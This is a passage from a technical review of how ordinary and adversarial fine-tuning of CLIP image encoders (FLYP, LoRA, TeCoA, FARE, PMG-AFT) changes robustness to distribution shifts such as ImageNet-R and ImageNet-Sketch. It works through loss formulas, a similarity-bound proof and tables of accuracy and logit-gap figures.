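The new head fits the new features *B*′*p*, but it is also applied to the old features *Bu*, which were absent from training. The pretrained features were consistent across both parts, and fine-tuning breaks that consistency. The model can therefore fit the training images perfectly and still do worse on shifted ones.

Kumar and colleagues proposed linear probing followed by fine-tuning, which fits the head first, with the features frozen, and then trains everything together. Because the head is already good when the features start to change, the errors are small and so are the changes to *B*.

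The argument is exact only for the linear network. ImageNet has 1.28 million training images, and an image of 224 by 224 pixels in three colours has about 150,000 values, so there are probably few directions, if any, that the training images miss completely. In practice, the argument supports only the weaker claim that features change least in the directions where the training images vary least. Real encoders also aren't linear, so fine-tuning on photographs can alter the features of a sketch in ways the formula doesn't describe.

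Wortsman and colleagues started fine-tuning from CLIP's zero-shot classifier rather than a random head, and the model still lost 12 points on ImageNet-A. A random head may make the damage worse, but the damage can occur without one. The zero-shot classifier has 76.6% accuracy on ImageNet, so it gets nearly a quarter of the test images wrong. Training to reduce such errors can still change the encoder's weights substantially over ten passes through the data.

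### New measurements and contrastive fine-tuning

If a good initial classification head isn't enough to preserve robustness, the loss function may be part of the problem. CLIP's pretraining adjusts both encoders to match images with captions. Ordinary fine-tuning uses a different loss over a fixed list of classes, and after the first step nothing keeps the image embeddings aligned with the text encoder.

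In 2023, Goyal and colleagues proposed fine-tuning CLIP with its original loss instead. They called their method FLYP, for "finetune like you pretrain", and Xing and colleagues' 2026 paper on adversarial fine-tuning begins its title with the same phrase. FLYP turns each label into a caption, such as "a photo of a dog", and trains both encoders to match images with these captions. The hope is that a model has less to unlearn when its training objective stays the same.

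In March 2026, Chopra and colleagues published results for both kinds of fine-tuning on ImageNet, using the small ViT-B/32 model:

| Test set | Original CLIP | Ordinary fine-tuning | FLYP |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 63.35% | 74.86% | 72.15% |
| ImageNet-V2 | 56.48% | 63.75% | 62.22% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 41.44% | 43.34% | 42.22% |
| ImageNet-R | 68.83% | 60.85% | 64.38% |
| ImageNet-A | 32.69% | 22.47% | 30.06% |

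Ordinary fine-tuning lowered this model's accuracy by 8 points on ImageNet-R and 10 on ImageNet-A. Its logit gap on ImageNet-R fell from +0.25 to −0.65. The fall is still more than 0.7 if the gap is computed with a slope of 0.76 instead of 1.

On ImageNet-V2, accuracy rose by 7 points while the logit gap fell by 0.24, or by 0.11 if we assume the lower slope. The loss of effective robustness on this dataset is therefore small, and its size depends on the assumed line.

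The Sketch figure for ordinary fine-tuning may be unreliable. Chopra and colleagues report the same number, 43.34%, for WiSE-FT, which may be a copying error. The figure also differs from the pattern in other models. Accuracy on sketches fell from 48.30% to 45.10% for their larger ViT-B/16, and it fell for both CLIP models in the 2021 measurements. The ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A results are better supported, since accuracy on both sets fell for all of these models.

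FLYP improved ImageNet accuracy less than ordinary fine-tuning did, but it kept more of the original accuracy on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A. Its logit gap on ImageNet-R fell to −0.36, a drop about two thirds as large as under ordinary fine-tuning. With the ViT-B/16, FLYP was more accurate than ordinary fine-tuning on all five test sets, but it was 6.2 points below the original CLIP on ImageNet-R (71.40% against 77.60%).

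The results on classes outside ImageNet are harder to interpret. Across eight other datasets, the original ViT-B/32 averaged 59.31%, the ordinary fine-tuned model 57.21% and FLYP only 54.37%. FLYP lowered accuracy on car models from 51.47% to 33.72%. But the ViT-B/16's average rose from 64.92% to 71.48% under ordinary fine-tuning and to 69.91% under FLYP. It is unclear why training on ImageNet would make the ViT-B/16 better at classifying satellite images (54.70% to 68.50%) and the ViT-B/32 worse (45.27% to 41.18%), so these averages are weak evidence for or against either method.

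Fine-tuning can still erode robustness when it keeps the contrastive loss. In 2021, Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned both encoders of another model, BASIC-L, with a contrastive loss on half of ImageNet's training images. Accuracy rose by less than 2 points on ImageNet but fell from 95.7% to 84.3% on ImageNet-R and from 76.2% to 68.0% on ImageNet-Sketch. Keeping the contrastive loss may reduce the damage, but the choice of training images still matters.

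Neither kind of fine-tuning protects against attacks. At an attack budget of 4/255, both ViT-B/32 models in the 2026 comparison had an adversarial accuracy of 0.01% or less on every ImageNet-based test set.

### What remains after fine-tuning

After fine-tuning, CLIP is still more robust than an ordinary ImageNet classifier. Crabbé and colleagues fine-tuned zero-shot models with five image encoders and several pretraining sets. Effective robustness fell in each case but remained significant for almost all the pretraining sets. Encoders trained only on ImageNet had no effective robustness. This agrees with the table above, where the fine-tuned CLIP models keep 13 and 21 points.

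OpenAI's researchers were more pessimistic in 2021, describing the benefit as mostly gone after they fitted a classifier to all of ImageNet. Measured against the fitted line, the comparable model of Wortsman and colleagues keeps about 27 points of its 38-point benefit. The results differ partly because OpenAI's team compared its adapted model with the best earlier ImageNet models, some of which had also trained on much larger datasets. The team also averaged over seven shifts instead of five.

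Crabbé and colleagues then looked for changes inside the encoder. In many zero-shot CLIP models, a few entries of each image embedding are far larger than the rest. These are called outlier features, and kurtosis is a simple way to detect them. For an embedding with *d* entries *h*ᵢ, whose mean is μ and standard deviation σ, it is

$$K=\frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d}\left(\frac{h_i-\mu}{\sigma}\right)^4$$

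Kurtosis is 3 for entries drawn from a normal distribution, and a few very large entries, called outlier features, push it much higher. Kurtosis averaged over ImageNet's test images was well above 3 for most of the robust zero-shot models. After fine-tuning on ImageNet, the outlier features were gone. Encoders with no effective robustness, including CLIP models trained only on ImageNet-Captions, also had no outlier features.

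Kurtosis could be a useful warning sign, because calculating it requires no shifted images or labels. But it can't fully explain robustness, because the fine-tuned models had lost their outlier features and were still more robust than models trained on ImageNet alone. They kept some "privileged directions" (directions in the embedding space with an unusually large influence on the classifier's output), although these were weaker than before. The evidence is a correlation across models, so it doesn't show that removing outlier features causes the loss of robustness.

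### How much depends on the training settings

How much robustness CLIP loses depends on choices that researchers often treat as details. The most important seems to be the learning rate, which scales every update to the weights. Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned a ViT-B/16 for ten epochs at two learning rates, 3 × 10⁻⁵ and 3 × 10⁻⁶. ImageNet accuracy differed by only 0.3 points, but accuracy on shifted images differed by as much as 8. Raising the learning rate from 10⁻⁷ to 3 × 10⁻⁵ increased ImageNet accuracy by 5 points and reduced accuracy on the shifted sets by 8.

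Someone who chooses the learning rate by ImageNet accuracy alone could therefore pick a much less robust model for almost no benefit. Similarly, one method can look more robust than another simply because its developers used gentler training settings.

Xia (2026), in *Matched-Learning-Rate Analysis of Attention Drift and Transfer Retention in Fine-Tuned CLIP*, controlled for this by running full fine-tuning of the image encoder and LoRA (low-rank adaptation) at the same four learning rates, from 10⁻⁶ to 5 × 10⁻⁵. LoRA freezes the original weight matrices and trains a small correction to some of them. Each correction is the product of two thin matrices, so it has far fewer trainable parameters than the matrix it corrects. The study used a ViT-B/32, five random seeds and two training sets, EuroSAT (satellite images) and Oxford-IIIT Pets (cat and dog breeds), for a total of 80 runs.

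After each run, Xia tested zero-shot accuracy on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, where the original CLIP scored 60.22%. The figures are averages over all learning rates and seeds:

| Training set | Method | Accuracy on the training task | Zero-shot accuracy on CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EuroSAT | Full fine-tuning | 98.96% | 11.28% |
| EuroSAT | LoRA | 96.59% | 45.13% |
| Pets | Full fine-tuning | 88.94% | 8.54% |
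| Pets | LoRA | 70.76% | 58.01% |

Full fine-tuning destroyed most of CLIP's ability to classify CIFAR-100, while LoRA kept much more of it. But the averages for Pets overstate LoRA's advantage. At the lowest learning rate, LoRA reached only 19.13% on the training task, so it preserved the original model mainly by learning very little. At the best settings, which give a fairer comparison, LoRA reached 91.91% on Pets and kept 51.91% accuracy on CIFAR-100, while full fine-tuning reached 91.20% and kept about 5%.

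Xia also measured how widely the encoder spreads its attention over an image. Runs that kept a broader spread tended to keep more zero-shot accuracy, with a correlation of 0.90 on Pets and 0.61 on EuroSAT. Xia treats this as a description of how far the encoder has changed and doesn't claim that narrower attention causes the drop in accuracy.

These losses are much larger than any in the ImageNet experiments. CIFAR-100 has different classes from the training sets, so the test measures forgetting of classes as well as of kinds of image. Satellite scenes and pet breeds are also far narrower than ImageNet. The study doesn't include ImageNet or its shifted versions, so its percentages can't be assumed to hold for them.

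LoRA's advantage may not carry over either. When Chopra and colleagues fine-tuned a ViT-B/32 on ImageNet with LoRA, it reached 72.8% on ImageNet and a combined average of 55.0% on three shifted sets and eight other datasets. Ordinary fine-tuning scored slightly higher on both, at 74.86% and 56.59%. Their LoRA corrections were larger than Xia's, with a rank of 64 instead of 8, which gives the model more freedom to move away from its original weights.

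## What adversarial fine-tuning optimises

Like ordinary fine-tuning, adversarial fine-tuning trains CLIP's encoder on a narrow set of photographs, so it can erode robustness in the same way. Unlike ordinary fine-tuning, it uses adversarially perturbed photographs, and some methods also keep the encoder close to the original CLIP. Most published results use one of three losses, TeCoA, FARE or PMG-AFT. TeCoA trains the encoder to match each image to its correct class name. According to *Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models* (2026), FARE preserves the original model's features, while PMG-AFT preserves its predictions.

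### One training step

Each training step uses PGD to perturb a batch of clean images, typically 128 or 256, then updates the image encoder's weights to lower the loss on the perturbed images. FARE needs no text, whereas TeCoA and PMG-AFT compare the images with one prompt per training class, which the frozen text encoder embeds in advance.

Every PGD step needs a forward and backward pass through the encoder, so a batch with ten attack steps takes roughly eleven times as much compute as in ordinary fine-tuning. PMG-AFT needs even more because it also runs the original model. *Pre-trained Model Guided Fine-Tuning for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which introduced PMG-AFT, reports that one pass through a small training set takes 234 seconds with ordinary fine-tuning, 551 with TeCoA and 849 with PMG-AFT.

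TeCoA and FARE train the encoder on clean images only indirectly, without computing a loss on them. A perturbation of zero is always within the attacker's budget, so the worst-case loss is at least as high as the clean loss, and reducing the worst-case loss also limits the clean loss. This applies only to the training images and images very close to them. It does not extend to sketches, for example, because a sketch differs from any photograph by far more than 4/255 per pixel.

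### TeCoA: matching the correct class name

Mao, Geng and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness for Large-Scale Models*, introduced TeCoA, short for text-guided contrastive adversarial training. Let *z* = *x* + δ be an attacked image and *s*ₖ(*z*) the cosine similarity between its embedding and the prompt for class *k*. With *K* training classes and correct class *y*, the loss is

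$$L_{\text{TeCoA}}(z,y)=-\log\frac{e^{s_y(z)/\tau}}{\sum_{k=1}^{K}e^{s_k(z)/\tau}}$$

This is cross-entropy over CLIP's zero-shot classifier. The temperature τ is a small number that magnifies differences between similarities. Schlarmann and colleagues leave it out of their formula, but some scaling is necessary because cosine similarities lie between −1 and 1. With 1,000 classes and no scaling, even a perfect encoder would give the correct class a probability below 1%.

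If *p*ₖ is the probability that the model gives class *k*, the loss responds to each similarity as follows:

$$\frac{\partial L_{\text{TeCoA}}}{\partial s_k}=\frac{p_k-\mathbf{1}[k=y]}{\tau}$$

The indicator **1**[*k* = *y*] is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. Training therefore moves the attacked image's embedding towards the correct prompt and away from the wrong ones, most strongly from those to which the model currently assigns high probability.

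Adversarial fine-tuning with text embeddings as targets (TeCoA) gives much higher clean and adversarial accuracy than standard adversarial training. The leaderboard on the code page for *Understanding and Benchmarking Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness for Foundation Models* (2023) lists a clean accuracy of 64.56% for the original CLIP, 55.97% for TeCoA and 18.49% for standard adversarial training. Adversarial accuracy was 38.18% for TeCoA and 10.62% for standard adversarial training.

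TeCoA's loss compares every image with the same fixed prompts, whereas CLIP's pretraining loss compares each image with the varied captions in its batch. Xing and colleagues point out that many images of a class share a single prompt in TeCoA, which may damage the encoder. The loss does not reward the encoder for distinguishing two breeds or two car models that have the same label.

The loss depends only on differences between similarities. TinyImageNet, a smaller training set that some papers use, has 200 classes and therefore 199 independent differences, while a ViT-B/32 embedding has 512 dimensions. At least 313 of those dimensions don't affect the ranking of the training classes, so training can move an image within them without changing the loss. ImageNet's 1,000 classes may leave no such dimensions, but even then the loss rewards separating the classes and doesn't require the similarities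 to keep their pretrained values.

Schlarmann and colleagues criticise TeCoA on two grounds. Its loss uses only the text embeddings of the training classes, so fine-tuning can distort the encoder's response to new classes. The loss also doesn't constrain the length of the image embedding, because cosine similarity depends only on direction. LLaVA uses embeddings without scaling them to length one, so a change in length can degrade its performance.

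Neither problem directly explains a loss of accuracy on ImageNet-R or ImageNet-Sketch. All their classes come from ImageNet, so an encoder trained with TeCoA on ImageNet has already trained against all their class names. Zero-shot classification also ignores the length of the embeddings. The cause must therefore lie with the images. TeCoA brings photographs of dogs closer to the dog prompt, but its objective has no term for drawings of dogs.

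### FARE: matching the original embedding

Schlarmann and colleagues designed FARE (fine-tuning for adversarially robust embeddings) to avoid both problems. It uses neither labels nor text. With *f*₀ for the original encoder and *f*_φ for the one in training, the loss for an image is

$$L_{\text{FARE}}(x)=\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\big\|f_\phi(x+\delta)-f_0(x)\big\|_2^2$$

The attack searches for the perturbation that moves an image's embedding furthest from the original model's embedding of the clean image, and training reduces that distance. Because the target is a complete embedding, the loss constrains both direction and length. If the loss reached zero, the new encoder would reproduce the original embedding of every training image, with or without an attack.

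In practice the loss doesn't reach zero. Schlarmann and colleagues measured the average squared distance from the original clean embedding on 500 ImageNet validation images, using an attack budget of 4/255:

| Encoder | Clean images | Attacked images |
|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 0.0 | 903.8 |
| TeCoA, trained at 2/255 | 236.9 | 301.9 |
| TeCoA, trained at 4/255 | 292.7 | 335.0 |
| FARE, trained at 2/255 | 32.7 | 103.9 |
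| FARE, trained at 4/255 | 47.6 | 81.9 |

FARE makes embeddings much more stable under attack but slightly distorts clean ones. TeCoA's embeddings are also fairly stable, but most of their distance from the original embeddings is present before any attack. Some of that distance may be a change in length, which wouldn't affect zero-shot classification.

### What FARE's similarity bound guarantees

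FARE's loss contains no text, yet classification depends on similarity to text. Schlarmann and colleagues connect the two with a theorem. For any image *x* and any text *t*,

$$\big|\cos(f_\phi(x),g(t))-\cos(f_0(x),g(t))\big|\le\min\!\left(\frac{2}{\|f_0(x)\|_2},\frac{2}{\|f_\phi(x)\|_2}\right)\|f_\phi(x)-f_0(x)\|_2$$

The proof is short. Write *u* for the original image embedding and *v* for the new one. The text embedding has length one after scaling, so the change in cosine similarity can't exceed the distance between the scaled image embeddings. That distance splits into two parts:

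$$\left\|\frac{u}{\|u\|}-\frac{v}{\|v\|}\right\|\le\frac{\|u-v\|}{\|u\|}+\frac{\big|\|v\|-\|u\|\big|}{\|u\|}\le\frac{2\|u-v\|}{\|u\|}$$

The last step holds because two vectors can't differ in length by more than the distance between them. Swapping *u* and *v* gives the same bound with ‖*v*‖ in the denominator, and the theorem takes the smaller of the two.

If an embedding of length 10 moves by a distance of 1, its similarity to any text changes by at most 0.2. The correct class could lose 0.2 while a rival gains 0.2, so the bound guarantees an unchanged prediction only if the correct class was ahead by more than 0.4. Even on ImageNet photographs, FARE's remaining distortion is large enough to reduce clean accuracy, which fell from 74.9% to 70.4% with training at 4/255.

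The theorem holds for sketches as well as photographs, and for any class name, but it guarantees a small change in similarity only when the change in embedding is small. FARE's training reduces the change in embedding on ImageNet photographs, and no term in the loss measures it on sketches. If a sketch's embedding moves a long way, the theorem's bound is too large to be useful.

The FARE loss constrains the encoder only on images within the attack budget of a training photograph. An encoder could map each of these images to the original CLIP embedding of the clean photograph, and map every other image to one arbitrary vector. As long as no two training photographs are nearly identical, its FARE loss would be zero, even though it gives every sketch the same embedding.

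A real encoder is unlikely to behave like this. It starts from CLIP's weights and uses the same weights for photographs and sketches, so preserving its response to photographs probably helps preserve its response to sketches. FARE keeps more ImageNet-R accuracy than TeCoA. How much carries over depends on how the network generalises, which the bound can't predict.

The weights are also free to change. For a ViT-B/32 fine-tuned on ImageNet, Chopra and colleagues divided the size of the weight change by the size of the original weights. The ratio was 0.47 for TeCoA and 0.43 for FARE, compared with 0.38 for ordinary fine-tuning. FARE changed the weights almost as much as TeCoA did, although its loss is designed to keep the embeddings of training images from changing.

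### PMG-AFT: matching the original predictions

PMG-AFT (pre-trained model guided adversarial fine-tuning) keeps TeCoA's loss and adds two terms. Let *P*_φ(*z*) be the class probabilities from the encoder in training and *P*₀(*z*) those from the original CLIP, both calculated with the training set's prompts. The loss is

$$L_{\text{PMG}}=L_{\text{TeCoA}}(z,y)+\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}\big(P_\phi(z)\,\|\,P_0(z)\big)+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(P_\phi(z)\,\|\,P_\phi(x)\big)$$

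KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_k P_k\log\frac{P_k}{Q_k}$$

The first added term compares the new model's outputs with the original model's, and the second compares the new model's outputs on attacked and clean versions of the same image. Each term is zero when the two sets of outputs agree. Wang and colleagues set both α and β to 1.

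In the first added term, the original CLIP also receives the attacked image, whereas FARE uses its output for the clean image. This term can therefore conflict with the TeCoA loss. The two encoders are identical at the start of training, so a perturbation that makes one model misclassify an image has the same effect on the other. The original model may then give the correct class a very low probability, and the divergence penalises the new model for giving it a high one. The conflict probably eases as the encoders become less similar, because PGD computes its perturbations against the new encoder only.

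Wang and colleagues tested the terms one at a time by training on TinyImageNet and averaging accuracy over 16 datasets:

| Loss | Clean accuracy | Adversarial accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| TeCoA | 46.99% | 26.96% |
| With the original-model term | 58.28% | 28.44% |
| With both added terms | 55.72% | 32.04% |

The term that ties the fine-tuned model to the original restores most of the clean accuracy, and the term that ties attacked outputs to clean ones accounts for most of the gain under attack. The 16 datasets include ImageNet but none of its five shifted versions, so the table doesn't show whether these terms protect accuracy on sketches or renditions.

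Another variant matched the original model's features instead of its class probabilities. Its clean accuracy was 38.32% with L2 distance between features and 52.98% with cosine distance, compared with 55.71% for matching probabilities. This isn't a direct test of FARE, which uses the clean image as its target and has no competing objective based on class labels.

PMG-AFT preserves more of CLIP's original behaviour on training images than TeCoA does. The original probabilities reflect which wrong classes resemble the right one, and the added term encourages the encoder to preserve those relations. But the term is computed only over the training set's class names and only on attacked training photographs. Like the other two losses, PMG-AFT has no term that constrains the encoder's response to sketches.

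Chopra and colleagues found that PMG-AFT's weights moved much less, with a ratio of 0.13. The loss doesn't penalise weight changes directly, so the smaller movement must come from matching outputs or from the training settings.

### Settings that make results hard to compare

Papers that use the same loss often train with different settings. The first three rows below list the settings from the papers that introduced each method, and the last row is from a comparison by Xing and colleagues, who retrained all three.

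| Recipe | Training set | Encoder | Training budget | PGD steps | Passes over the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TeCoA (2022) | ImageNet | ViT-B/32 | 1/255 | 2 | 10 |
| FARE (2024) | ImageNet | ViT-L/14 | 2/255 or 4/255 | 10 | 2 |
| PMG-AFT (2024) | TinyImageNet | ViT-B/32 | 1/255 to 4/255 | 2 or 10 | 10 |
| Comparison (2026) | ImageNet | ViT-B/32 | 1/255 | 2 | Early stopping |

The PMG-AFT paper gives two attack steps in its setup description and ten in its main results. Xing and colleagues stop training when adversarial accuracy on TinyImageNet hasn't improved for ten passes, regardless of clean accuracy on shifted images.

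Schlarmann and colleagues retrained TeCoA on a ViT-B/32 at the original budget of 1/255, using ten attack steps and two passes over ImageNet instead of two steps and ten passes, so each image still received 20 attack steps in total. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) notes that they also replaced SGD with AdamW. Clean ImageNet accuracy was 54.6% with the old recipe and 70.3% with the new one, against 62.2% for the original CLIP. The same loss can therefore lower or raise ImageNet accuracy by about 8 points, depending on the training recipe. On 13 other datasets, the new recipe raised average accuracy only from 50.3% to 53.1%.

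When Schlarmann and colleagues raised FARE's learning rate from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴, clean ImageNet accuracy hardly changed (51.1% to 51.7%) and adversarial accuracy at 4/255 rose from 14.8% to 20.2%. But average clean accuracy on the other datasets fell from 48.6% to 44.4%, so they chose the lower rate.

Adversarial fine-tuning can raise or lower CLIP's accuracy on clean images depending on the training set. Wang and colleagues trained their PMG-AFT model on TinyImageNet, whose 100,000 images they enlarged from 64 by 64 pixels to 224 by 224. It scored 56.75% on clean ImageNet images, about 5 points below the original CLIP, whereas the version that Xing and colleagues trained on ImageNet itself scored 2 points above the original. TinyImageNet also lacks 800 of ImageNet's classes, so if a model trained on it loses accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch, the loss could reflect unfamiliar classes as well as an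 unfamiliar style.

A competing method may score low on ImageNet because its settings were chosen for different data. *AGFT* (2026) retuned PMG-AFT's learning rate because the method's defaults came from the smaller dataset, but left the other settings unchanged. A comparison is most informative when one team has trained every model on the same images, with the same encoder and budget, and tuned each method separately.

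## Accuracy on shifted images after adversarial fine-tuning

Since the losses of TeCoA, FARE and PMG-AFT have no term for sketches or renditions, only testing can show how much accuracy on such images survives. Three papers provide most of the evidence:

| Source | Encoder | Methods | Training budget | Shifted test sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schlarmann and colleagues | ViT-L/14 | TeCoA, FARE | 2/255 and 4/255 | ImageNet-R, Sketch |
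| Xing and colleagues | ViT-B/32 | PMG-AFT | 1/255 | ImageNet-R, Sketch, ObjectNet, ImageNet-A |
| Chopra and colleagues | ViT-B/32, ViT-B/16 | TeCoA, FARE, PMG-AFT, LAAT | 4/255 | ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-R, Sketch, ImageNet-A |

Every adversarially fine-tuned encoder in the table was trained on ImageNet and on none of the shifted datasets. LAAT, which Li and colleagues introduced in 2024, aligns image features with text anchors, much as TeCoA does.

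Most of the figures come from teams that were promoting a method other than the one tested. The exception is FARE in the first row, which Schlarmann and colleagues invented. The papers publish only accuracies, so the logit gaps below are calculated from them with the formula given earlier. Changes in the gap are calculated from unrounded values.

### Encoders that kept their ImageNet accuracy

Results are easiest to interpret for encoders whose ImageNet accuracy hardly changed, because almost any accuracy they lost on a shifted set is a loss of effective robustness. Each of the three papers contains one such encoder. The figures in brackets are changes in the logit gap.

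| Test set | TeCoA, ViT-L/14, 4/255 | PMG-AFT, ViT-B/16, 4/255 | PMG-AFT, ViT-B/32, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 74.9% → 75.2% | 68.35% → 68.50% | 59.75% → 61.74% |
| ImageNet-V2 | – | 61.90% → 54.80% (−0.30) | – |
| ImageNet-R | 87.9% → 74.3% (−0.94) | 77.60% → 61.20% (−0.79) | 65.10% → 59.94% (−0.30) |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 59.6% → 54.2% (−0.24) | 48.30% → 38.40% (−0.41) | 39.47% → 36.91% (−0.19) |
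| ObjectNet | – | – | 33.28% → 21.47% (−0.68) |
| ImageNet-A | – | 50.10% → 12.30% | 29.71% → 12.32% |

Accuracy falls on every shifted set in the table. The losses on ImageNet-R range from 5 to 16 points, and those on ImageNet-A are far larger. The table gives no logit gap for ImageNet-A because its relationship with ImageNet accuracy bends sharply. Standard models in this range of ImageNet accuracy score close to chance on ImageNet-A, so nearly all of CLIP's accuracy on it counts as effective robustness. The ViT-B/16 lost about three quarters of that accuracy, and the ViT-B/32 lost more than half.

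Standard ImageNet classifiers lose 11 to 14 points of accuracy between ImageNet and ImageNet-V2, the mildest of the shifts. The original CLIP ViT-B/16 loses only 6.5 points, but after PMG-AFT it loses 13.7, so it no longer has a visible advantage over standard classifiers on this shift.

Adversarial fine-tuning with a budget of only 1/255 lowered the ViT-B/32's average accuracy on the four shifted sets from 41.89% to 32.66%. The line that Crabbé and colleagues fitted, which also covers ImageNet-V2, rises by about one point between the model's ImageNet accuracies before and after fine-tuning. By that estimate, average effective robustness fell by roughly 10 points.

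The prompts could explain part of this encoder's loss, but they can't be the main cause, because the two largest losses occur on sets tested with a "photo" prompt. Xing and colleagues use that prompt for ImageNet, ImageNet-A and ObjectNet. They test ImageNet-R with "This is an artistic rendering of" and ImageNet-Sketch with "This is a sketch of", each followed by the class name. If PMG-AFT also trained with the "photo" prompt, its image embeddings may fit these other two prompts less well.

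Of ObjectNet's 313 classes, 200 are absent from ImageNet. If the test includes those classes, some of the 11.8-point loss may come from unfamiliar classes rather than odd viewpoints. This effect could be substantial, since the same PMG-AFT encoder lost an average of 7.8 points on 14 other datasets, most of which have classes that differ from ImageNet's. Unfamiliar classes can't explain the larger loss on ImageNet-A, because all of its classes occur in ImageNet.

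### TeCoA and FARE with the same settings

Schlarmann and colleagues fine-tuned the same ViT-L/14 with TeCoA and with FARE, using the same optimiser, learning rate and number of epochs. Their comparison therefore separates the effect of the loss function from that of the amount of training.

| Encoder | ImageNet | ImageNet-R | Logit gap | ImageNet-Sketch | Logit gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 74.9% | 87.9% | +0.89 | 59.6% | −0.70 |
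| TeCoA, 2/255 | 80.2% | 80.1% | −0.01 | 58.4% | −1.06 |
| TeCoA, 4/255 | 75.2% | 74.3% | −0.05 | 54.2% | −0.94 |
| FARE, 2/255 | 74.2% | 85.5% | +0.72 | 59.7% | −0.66 |
| FARE, 4/255 | 70.4% | 80.2% | +0.53 | 56.7% | −0.60 |

With TeCoA, accuracy on ImageNet-R falls by 7.8 points at a budget of 2/255 and by 13.6 points at 4/255, but the logit gap falls by about 0.9 at both budgets. At 2/255, the encoder also gains 5.3 points on ImageNet, and a standard model with that gain would have improved on ImageNet-R too. Judged by the logit gap, most of TeCoA's damage to effective robustness on ImageNet-R already occurs at 2/255, and doubling the budget mainly lowers accuracy in general.

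FARE does much less damage than TeCoA. Its gap on ImageNet-R falls by 0.17 at 2/255 and by roughly twice as much, 0.36, at 4/255. At 4/255, FARE is almost 5 points less accurate than TeCoA on ImageNet but 6 points more accurate on ImageNet-R. Choosing between the two encoders by ImageNet accuracy would therefore favor TeCoA, which does worse on both shifted sets.

On sketches, FARE loses no effective robustness. The encoder trained at 2/255 stays within 0.1 points of the original's accuracy. The one trained at 4/255 loses 2.9 points, less than its ImageNet loss would suggest, and its gap rises by 0.11. With a slope of 0.76 instead of 1, the gap still rises by 0.05.

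TeCoA at 2/255 loses only 1.2 points on sketches, but this understates its loss of robustness because the encoder became much better on ImageNet. Its logit gap fell by 0.36, which is more than the 4/255 encoder's gap fell, even though that encoder lost 5.4 points on sketches.

The choice of settings may have favoured FARE a little. Schlarmann and colleagues chose the learning rate by testing FARE's average accuracy with a smaller encoder on 13 datasets, including ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch. They didn't run a separate search for TeCoA. The same settings improved TeCoA over its original recipe, so they can't have been badly wrong for it, but a separate search might have kept more of its accuracy on renditions.

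Sampling error is too small to matter for most of these clean accuracies. On ImageNet-R, which has 30,000 images, the standard error of an accuracy near 80% is about 0.2 points. Variation between training runs could be larger, but the table contains only one run for each setting.

### When ImageNet accuracy falls too

Chopra and colleagues provide the widest comparison, testing four methods on two encoders at 4/255. Most of their adversarially fine-tuned encoders are also less accurate on ImageNet, so the raw drops in accuracy on shifted images reflect both a general decline in accuracy and a loss of robustness to shift. The figures in brackets are logit gaps.

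| Encoder and method | ImageNet | ImageNet-V2 | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32, original | 63.35% | 56.48% (−0.29) | 68.83% (+0.24) | 41.44% (−0.89) | 32.69% |
| TeCoA | 52.54% | 41.10% (−0.46) | 44.54% (−0.32) | 25.89% (−1.15) | 5.11% |
| FARE | 47.38% | 39.00% (−0.34) | 47.79% (+0.02) | 28.63% (−0.81) | 5.97% |
| PMG-AFT | 58.20% | 43.50% (−0.59) | 50.30% (−0.32) | 31.10% (−1.13) | 8.22% |
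| LAAT | 55.46% | 42.30% (−0.53) | 48.90% (−0.26) | 30.15% (−1.06) | 12.23% |
| ViT-B/16, original | 68.35% | 61.90% (−0.28) | 77.60% (+0.47) | 48.30% (−0.84) | 50.10% |
| TeCoA | 66.80% | 52.30% (−0.61) | 57.20% (−0.41) | 32.10% (−1.45) | 8.50% |
| FARE | 58.20% | 49.80% (−0.34) | 59.30% (+0.05) | 35.40% (−0.93) | 9.20% |
| PMG-AFT | 68.50% | 54.80% (−0.58) | 61.20% (−0.32) | 38.40% (−1.25) | 12.30% |
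| LAAT | 64.20% | 51.50% (−0.52) | 58.90% (−0.22) | 36.80% (−1.12) | 17.80% |

TeCoA lowers the ViT-B/32's accuracy by 24 points on ImageNet-R, but part of that loss reflects a general decline, since accuracy on ImageNet also fell by almost 11 points. If TeCoA had kept the original logit gap of +0.24 between the two datasets, an encoder with 52.54% accuracy on ImageNet would score 58.6% on ImageNet-R. The general decline therefore accounts for the 10.2 points between 68.8% and 58.6%, and the other 14.0 points are a loss of robustness. With a slope of 0.76 instead of 1, the split is 7.7 and 16.6 points.

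The next table applies the same calculation to all four methods on the ViT-B/32. Each range covers the two slopes.

| Method | Loss on ImageNet-R (points) | From the general decline | Remaining loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| TeCoA | 24.3 | 7.7–10.2 | 14.0–16.6 |
| FARE | 21.0 | 11.5–15.3 | 5.7–9.6 |
| PMG-AFT | 18.5 | 3.6–4.8 | 13.7–14.9 |
| LAAT | 19.9 | 5.6–7.4 | 12.5–14.3 |

FARE has the second-largest total loss and the smallest loss of robustness. PMG-AFT has the smallest total loss, and most of it is a loss of robustness. PMG-AFT is the better choice for a user who wants correct answers, because it has the highest accuracy of the four on ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch with both encoders. FARE looks best only when the comparison is how much more adversarial fine-tuning harms accuracy on renditions than on photographs.

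Two apparently conflicting results for FARE also become more similar once the general decline in accuracy is removed. Training at 4/255 lowered ImageNet-R accuracy by only 7.7 points for the ViT-L/14 tested by Schlarmann and colleagues, but by 21.0 points for the ViT-B/32 tested by Chopra and colleagues. With a slope of 0.76, the change in the gap is −0.41 for the larger encoder and −0.39 for the smaller one. Nearly all of the difference in ImageNet-R losses therefore comes from how much accuracy each encoder lost on ImageNet.

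#### Comparison with ordinary fine-tuning

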